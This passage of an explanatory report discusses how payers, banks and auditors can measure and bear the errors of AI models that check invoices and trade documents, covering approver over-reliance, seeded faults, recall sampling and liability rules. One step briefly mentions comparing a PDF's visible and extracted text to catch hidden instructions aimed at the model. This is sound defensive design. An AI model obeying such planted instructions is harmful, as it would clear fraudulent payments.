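*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found in an experiment on tutoring decisions that when the AI was wrong, people who had seen its suggestion made the wrong choice more often than people who had not. Among those who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and online participants in 76%. The experiment didn't directly test whether it helps to have people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer.

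A recorded first judgement may also make people less willing to change their minds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 answers in which 27 people initially disagreed with an AI. Higher confidence in the first answer went with lower odds of switching to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after accounting for whether the AI was right. This reluctance to switch helps confident approvers when they are right, but may lead them to dismiss a useful warning when they are wrong.

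Recording the approver's decisions before and after they see the model's result helps the payer detect over-reliance. If an approver first decides to query a faulty invoice but pays it after the model clears it, the model has probably changed a correct decision into a wrong one. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance can't be inferred when the person's first decision already agrees with the AI.

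Requiring approvers to judge every invoice before seeing the model's result would use up most of the time the model saves. Requiring this for a random 5% of 10,000 invoices would cost $15,000, at $30 per invoice. These readings would let the payer estimate *h*, the share of faults an approver catches alone. They wouldn't measure *h*′, the share an approver catches after the model has cleared an invoice, because approvers would know that the model's result was missing and might read more carefully.

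### Listing what nobody checked

If the model reports only "cleared", the approver can't tell what the check left out. For the chairs, the model could more usefully report that the price and quantity match the order, that the file contains no receiving report, and that nobody has confirmed the new bank account. The approver could then look into those two gaps in a few minutes instead of rereading everything.

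Hölter and colleagues' program produces a record of this kind for medical bills. It lists each rule finding and each judgement on the notes, and marks an item as incomplete if the model didn't give a usable answer. A bill counts as supported only if every item has support and the bill passes the rules.

To notice missing information, the model has to know what the document should contain. Hölter and colleagues tested this on 14 billing items whose notes lacked something the fee catalogue required. When they gave the models the list of requirements, Gemma 4 31B correctly identified 13 of the 14 items, compared with 7 without the list. MedGemma went from 0 to 5, and the two Qwen models also improved. An explicit checklist may therefore partly remedy models' weakness with omissions, although this was a small test on invented cases.

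A fixed program should compile the list of unchecked items, because a model that overlooked the receiving report may also fail to list it. The list should also be short, because approvers will probably stop reading the warnings if every invoice carries the same 20. Hölter and colleagues didn't test their records on human reviewers, so it is unclear how much such a list would improve approvers' decisions.

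### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault placed among real documents to test whether a check detects it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a version in which an organisation secretly adds mistakes to an AI's output to see whether the people who work with it notice. A payer could mark a faulty invoice as cleared and pass it to an approver. Unlike the first judgement, this would measure *h*′ directly.

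Airports already test X-ray screeners this way. Software inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags and records how often the screeners notice them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that people detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare. The inserted images make threats appear more often and give screeners regular feedback. At many airports, European rules require screeners who find too few of the images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

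Seeding could also give approvers more reason to read closely. If a model clears 9,425 invoices and 20 of them are faulty, an approver finds at most one fault in about 470 invoices. Adding 100 invoices with seeded faults raises this to about one in 80. Reading the extra invoices costs $3,000 at $30 each, and preparing them takes additional time.

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the inserted threat images, but this may overstate how well they would find real threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items loose in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws could get better at finding inserted images without getting better at finding weapons.

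Seeded invoices could have similar giveaways, such as an unfamiliar supplier. The payer can make them more realistic by copying real invoices from regular suppliers and adding faults it has found before. The payment system also needs a hidden list of the seeded invoices so it won't pay one that an approver misses.

The payer shouldn't judge individual approvers on a few seeds. If an approver misses 3 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate is about 7% to 65%.

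### Measuring misses in use

Payers often judge a model by the files it flags, since people review those anyway. That review can show how many flags are wrong, but not how many faults the model missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 faults among the flagged invoices. The model's recall is 80% if the cleared invoices contain another 20 faults, but 20% if they contain another 320.

To find out which is true, the payer has to check a random sample of cleared invoices. If auditors check 1,500 of the 9,425 cleared invoices in the example and find 3 faulty ones, this suggests that about 19 of all the cleared invoices are faulty and that recall is about 81%. Because 3 is a small number, the 95% range is wide, from about 4 to 55 faulty invoices, which corresponds to recall between 95% and 59%. If 20 of the cleared invoices were faulty, a sample of 500 would miss all of them about a third of the time.

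Checking 1,500 invoices at $30 each costs $45,000. If the auditors rely only on the papers the model read, they will miss the same false deliveries and disguised misstatements, and the recall estimate will be too high. Auditors also need to call suppliers, count goods and examine bank records, which costs more per file. A payer with a small budget might do better to check fewer files thoroughly, include a larger share of the high-value ones, and adjust for that uneven selection when estimating the total.

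Testing the model with seeded faults takes less work because the payer already knows the answers. Suppose the model catches all 300 seeded faults. If its true miss rate were *m* and its misses were independent, the chance of this would be (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *m* is 1%. So the upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence, is about 1%. When the model misses none, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 seeded faults without a miss. The hackathon agent also missed none of 300, but Handschuh and colleagues give an upper limit of 1.3% because they use a two-sided 95% interval.

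The 1% applies only to faults like the seeded ones. A seeded fault usually changes one figure, while a fraudster may change all the related records. Lovering and colleagues found that even honest errors in financial reports can be much harder to detect than seeded ones. A payer could seed complete frauds with matching orders and delivery records, but these would still resemble the frauds it already knows about.

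The payer may also want to use the model's stated confidence to decide which invoices can skip human review. That confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 999 of every 1,000 invoices rated 99.9% certain to be sound really are. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that no method can detect miscalibration the size of the error rate when the sample is expected to contain fewer than about one error. At an error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 300 invoices is too small because it would contain only 0.3 errors on average. The payer would need at least about 1,000 invoices with known answers to test the stated confidence, and more if the model were more accurate.

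### The safeguards on one invoice

For the $10,000 chair invoice, the agency could apply the safeguards in this order:

1. **Receipt.** The agency accepts a signed, structured invoice if the supplier can send one. If it gets a PDF, software compares the visible text with the extracted text to look for hidden instructions.
2. **Fixed rules.** A program checks the sum, the invoice number and the price, then compares the order, the receiving report and the invoice. If the receiving report lists 36 chairs, it holds the payment.
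3. **Model.** A model with no access to payments reads the free text, where it may notice that the chairs are refurbished. Either the model or the rules can hold the invoice, and so does a missing answer.
4. **Payee.** If the bank account has changed, the agency checks the name on it and calls the supplier at the number in the contract.
5. **Approval.** Because the amount is above the limit for automatic payment, the certifying officer reads the file and the list of unchecked items. On a random share of invoices, the officer decides before seeing the model's result.
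6. **Transfer.** A separate program pays only the approved amount to the approved account, and blocks any seeded invoice.
7. **Sampling.** After payment, auditors recheck a random sample of the cleared invoices using outside evidence.

The invoice can still pass the first six steps if the receiving official signs for 40 chairs when only 36 arrived. An auditor could find the shortage by counting the chairs, but by then employees may have moved them to offices all over the building. The agency would do better to have a second person recount a random share of deliveries on the day they arrive.

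## Who bears the loss after a wrong clearance

If the agency pays for 40 chairs and later finds only 36, the supplier owes it $1,000. If the supplier has gone out of business, the agency is left with the loss and may try to recover it from the certifying officer, who is personally liable.

US law lets the government excuse an officer from repaying a wrong payment if the officer relied on official records and couldn't reasonably have discovered the mistake. A signed receiving report for 40 chairs would probably help an officer who approved payment for 40, but a model's clearance might not help if the receiving report in the same file listed 36. In a private company, the approver rarely repays anything, so the company usually bears the loss.

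### When a bank misses a discrepancy

Letters of credit have unusually exact rules about who bears the loss. Suppose an exporter sells 400 chairs for $100,000 under a credit that requires shipment by March 31, but the bill of lading is dated April 3. The exporter's bank, which the credit authorises to pay, checks the documents with a model that misses the late date. The bank pays the exporter, sends the documents to the buyer's bank, and asks that bank to reimburse it.

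The buyer's bank has its own five banking days to examine the documents. To refuse them under article 16 of the ICC's UCP 600, it must send a single notice stating that it refuses to pay, listing each discrepancy it relies on, and saying whether it is holding or returning the documents. If the documents arrive on a Monday and there are no holidays, the deadline is the close of the following Monday. Asking the buyer for a waiver doesn't extend the deadline.

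A bank that breaks these rules can no longer argue that the documents fail to comply. Lawyers call this preclusion. The loss therefore depends on what the buyer's bank does:

| Buyer's bank | Who is left with the loss |
|---|---|
| Finds the late date and refuses in time | Exporter's bank, unless it can recover the money from the exporter |
| Finds the late date but sends the notice a day late | Buyer's bank |
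| Misses the late date and pays | Buyer's bank |

In the last two cases, the buyer can normally refuse to reimburse its bank, because the buyer agreed to pay only for documents that complied. The bank may not lose the full $100,000, since the bill of lading usually gives it control of the chairs, which it can sell. If the buyer accepts the late shipment, no one has a loss to bear.

If both banks use models that tend to miss the same discrepancies, the second check rarely catches the first bank's mistakes, and the buyer's bank bears the loss. UCP 600 has no exception for a bank whose software made the error.

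Finding one discrepancy isn't always enough. Suppose the model flags a spelling difference that isn't a valid discrepancy and misses a late shipment. If the bank's notice mentions only the spelling, the bank can't send a second notice about the date. ICC's *786E Docdex Table of Contents* (2017), an index of disputes decided by the chamber's experts, includes a case about whether a bank had lost its right to refuse because it hadn't named a valid discrepancy in a single notice. A bank therefore needs high recall for individual errors, not just for faulty files.

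The notice also has to be specific. Trade Finance Global gives "Invoice not as per LC" as an example of a useless one, because the exporter can't tell what is wrong. If a model reports only that a file looks faulty, an examiner still has to find the discrepancy before the deadline.

Missing a discrepancy need not set a precedent. Under the ICC's *ISBP 821 Revision Draft 2* (2025), a draft update of its guide to examining documents, a bank that has accepted a discrepancy once may still refuse a similar one later.

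### Forged documents that appear to comply

If the exporter forges a bill of lading with the right date and ships nothing, the buyer bears the loss. Under article 34 of UCP 600, banks accept no liability for a document's "genuineness" or "falsification". The buyer's bank pays, collects $100,000 from the buyer, and leaves the buyer to pursue the exporter.

UCP 600 has no exception for fraud, but courts in many countries recognise one, typically when there is clear evidence of fraud by the exporter. A forgery detector's score would probably not be clear enough evidence, because detectors often flag genuine documents. A bank that refused to pay based only on a score could still have to pay, and could damage its reputation.

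These rules give banks a strong reason to buy models that find conflicting dates, but much less reason to buy models that find forgeries. A buyer worried about forgery would do better to require an inspection certificate in the credit from a firm it trusts, and then confirm the certificate with that firm before the bank pays.

### Money sent to the wrong account

When a payer sends $10,000 to a criminal because of a forged invoice, the real supplier still expects its money, so the payer may have to pay twice. Some rules shift part of this loss to banks.

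The UK's reimbursement rule of October 2024 initially covered consumers, very small businesses and small charities that criminals had tricked into making a bank transfer. They could claim up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Larger businesses had no such right, which may partly explain why business victims of invoice scams got back a much smaller share of their money in 2025 than personal customers.

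The EU is making similar changes through a new Payment Services Regulation, which negotiators agreed in late 2025. Payment firms will have to check the payee's name, much as UK banks do, and warn the payer of a mismatch, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*. Until now, only some EU firms have had to do this, and only for certain types of transfer. Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* adds that firms may have to cover fraud losses if the check fails.

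This could help a company whose clerk pays a forged invoice because the bank failed to report a mismatch. It probably won't help if the clerk ignored the bank's warning, or if the criminal opened an account in the supplier's name. Finologee also lists an opt-out from the check for customers who aren't consumers, so a business that opted out to speed up its payments might lose this protection.

The regulation's new refund right is narrower. As Freshfields explains, it covers consumers deceived by someone posing as their own payment provider, so a company that pays a fake supplier doesn't qualify. The provider must fully refund consumers who promptly tell it and the police, unless it can prove that they committed fraud or were grossly negligent.

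These rules do not apply yet. A European Parliament committee voted on the agreed text on May 5, 2026, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026). Mondaq's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* says the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, except for the payee check, which will apply after 27 months. The check therefore can't become mandatory under these rules before August 2028.

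### What US audit rules require

Lenders often rely on audited accounts, so a mistake by an auditor's software can also lead to a bad payment. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, amended its standards in 2024 to cover the use of software to analyze electronic records. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for most companies, the 2026 accounts will be the first affected.

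One new paragraph covers records that a company received from outsiders and then passed to its auditor, such as shipping documents. If the chair supplier gives its auditor an electronic file of carriers' records, the auditor must find out where the records came from and how the supplier received, stored and changed them. The auditor must also test either the records for alterations or the supplier's controls over them. This could expose a changed shipping date, which a model would have no basis for flagging if it read only the altered file.

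Large audit firms complained that they might have to test every record, at considerable cost. The SEC replied in its *Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024) that auditors could still adjust their work to the risk, and it encouraged the PCAOB to publish guidance. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip the separate test if they conclude there is no more than a "remote possibility" that alterations have made the information unreliable.

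That is reasonable for a low-risk file, but a dishonest client will try to make its file look low-risk. An auditor who has just received a clean report from an expensive tool may also be too quick to conclude that the possibility of alteration is remote.

The amendments also specify what auditors must do about items that need further investigation. In *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities*, Williams warned that auditors who don't investigate these items properly may miss misstatements. The SEC's summary of the amendments lists no corresponding duty to measure how many faulty items a tool fails to flag.

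More may change soon. The board's new standard on audit firms' quality control takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). Many of the people who wrote to the board about its priorities in spring 2026 wanted it to do more about AI (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*). In October, the American Institute of CPAs issued a practice aid that advises auditors to find out early how far a client relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

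### What the UK regulator found

For *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) reviewed how the six largest audit firms test their tools. All six tested tools before releasing them to audit teams, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly monitored how many teams used a tool, often for licensing purposes. Only two firms' approval forms explicitly recorded a tool's limitations.

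The firms supplied this information in 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids, so their monitoring may have improved since. Still, a firm that knows how many teams use a tool, but not what the tool misses, can't tell whether its audits are getting better. In guidance issued with the review, the FRC also required firms to document AI tools on the audit file, which at least makes it easier to find out later what a tool did.

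FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers both the risk that an AI tool's output is wrong and the risk that an auditor misreads a correct output. In one example, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises what it finds, and the auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract. Similarly, an approver could assume that a model has fully checked an invoice when it has checked only the arithmetic.

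The guidance suggests retesting a tool when an update materially changes its performance, which is sensible because some newer models did worse than older ones in Panda's test. Under the guidance, a tool that makes some errors may still be worth using if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable. But the guidance suggests only that monitoring may be valuable, and it leaves much of the detail to firms' judgement.

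In its factsheet on the guidance, the FRC states that the audit firm and the partner in charge "retain full responsibility for audit quality", so they can't excuse a bad audit by blaming the model. Whether a lender who relied on the audit can recover its money still depends on national law and on whether the auditor owed that lender a duty.

### Contracts and insurance

A payer might try to recover a loss from the company that sold it the model. But software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate and cap the seller's liability, often at about a year's fees.

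The web version of the FRC's own AI guidance, which an AI tool converted from a PDF, carries a similar notice at the top: "No human verification has been conducted of the converted content". The FRC also accepts no liability for losses from relying on the document, so a reader who acts on a conversion error bears any resulting loss.

Banks also write terms that limit their own liability. ICC received a query about letters of credit that let the issuing bank release discrepant documents to the buyer without notifying the exporter's side, once the buyer waives the discrepancies. One clause adds that the bank will have "no liability to the presenter" for doing so. An exporter that signs a sales contract without reading the credit may not learn of the clause until there is a dispute.

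Insurance may cover part of a loss from fraud. Crime policies often distinguish payments that staff were tricked into making from ordinary theft, and set a lower limit for them. Some insurers require the payer to have confirmed any change of bank details by phone, so a payer that relied on a model instead of calling could lose its cover. A crime policy would normally not pay for an honest billing error, because it isn't a crime.

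Suppose a payer sends $500,000 to a criminal after a model clears a forged invoice. If the software contract caps the seller's liability at $50,000 and the payer's insurance limit is $100,000, the payer still loses at least $350,000. If the seller's disclaimer released it from liability, the payer would lose $400,000.

### Approver, payer or supplier of the tool

One argument for making the approver liable is that the approver is the last person able to stop the payment. In an earlier example, a close reading of a cleared invoice cost $15 and saved the payer about $60 on average. If that $15 is the cost of the approver's own effort, the approver has a financial reason to read closely only when they would bear more than a quarter of any loss.

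Few employees could repay a quarter of a $500,000 loss. Employees who feared having to pay might delay sound invoices or refuse to approve large ones. Holding them liable is also unfair if the payer gives them only two minutes to check each invoice.

The payer decides which model to use, how much time approvers get, and whether anyone checks a sample of cleared invoices. This is a good reason to leave most of the loss with the payer, who usually bears it anyway. But the tool's supplier then has little reason to reduce misses that its customers may never discover, even though it could fix a weakness for all of them at once and usually knows about model changes before they do.

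Making the supplier pay for every miss would create other problems. In the example with 10,000 invoices, the model's misses cost $400,000, so the supplier would have to charge at least $40 more per invoice to cover them. The payer would in effect pay for the same losses in advance and no longer have a financial reason to keep its approvers alert. The supplier could also avoid liability by making the model flag almost everything, and the payer would bear the cost of reviewing the false alarms.

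A better contract would set targets for both recall and false alarms, test the model against them with seeded invoices its supplier hasn't seen, and make the supplier pay part of the loss when the model misses a target. If the supplier covered half of each loss, a close reading that takes $15 of effort would still save the payer $30. The payer should bear the whole loss when goods are never delivered, because it can send someone to count the chairs and the model's supplier can't.
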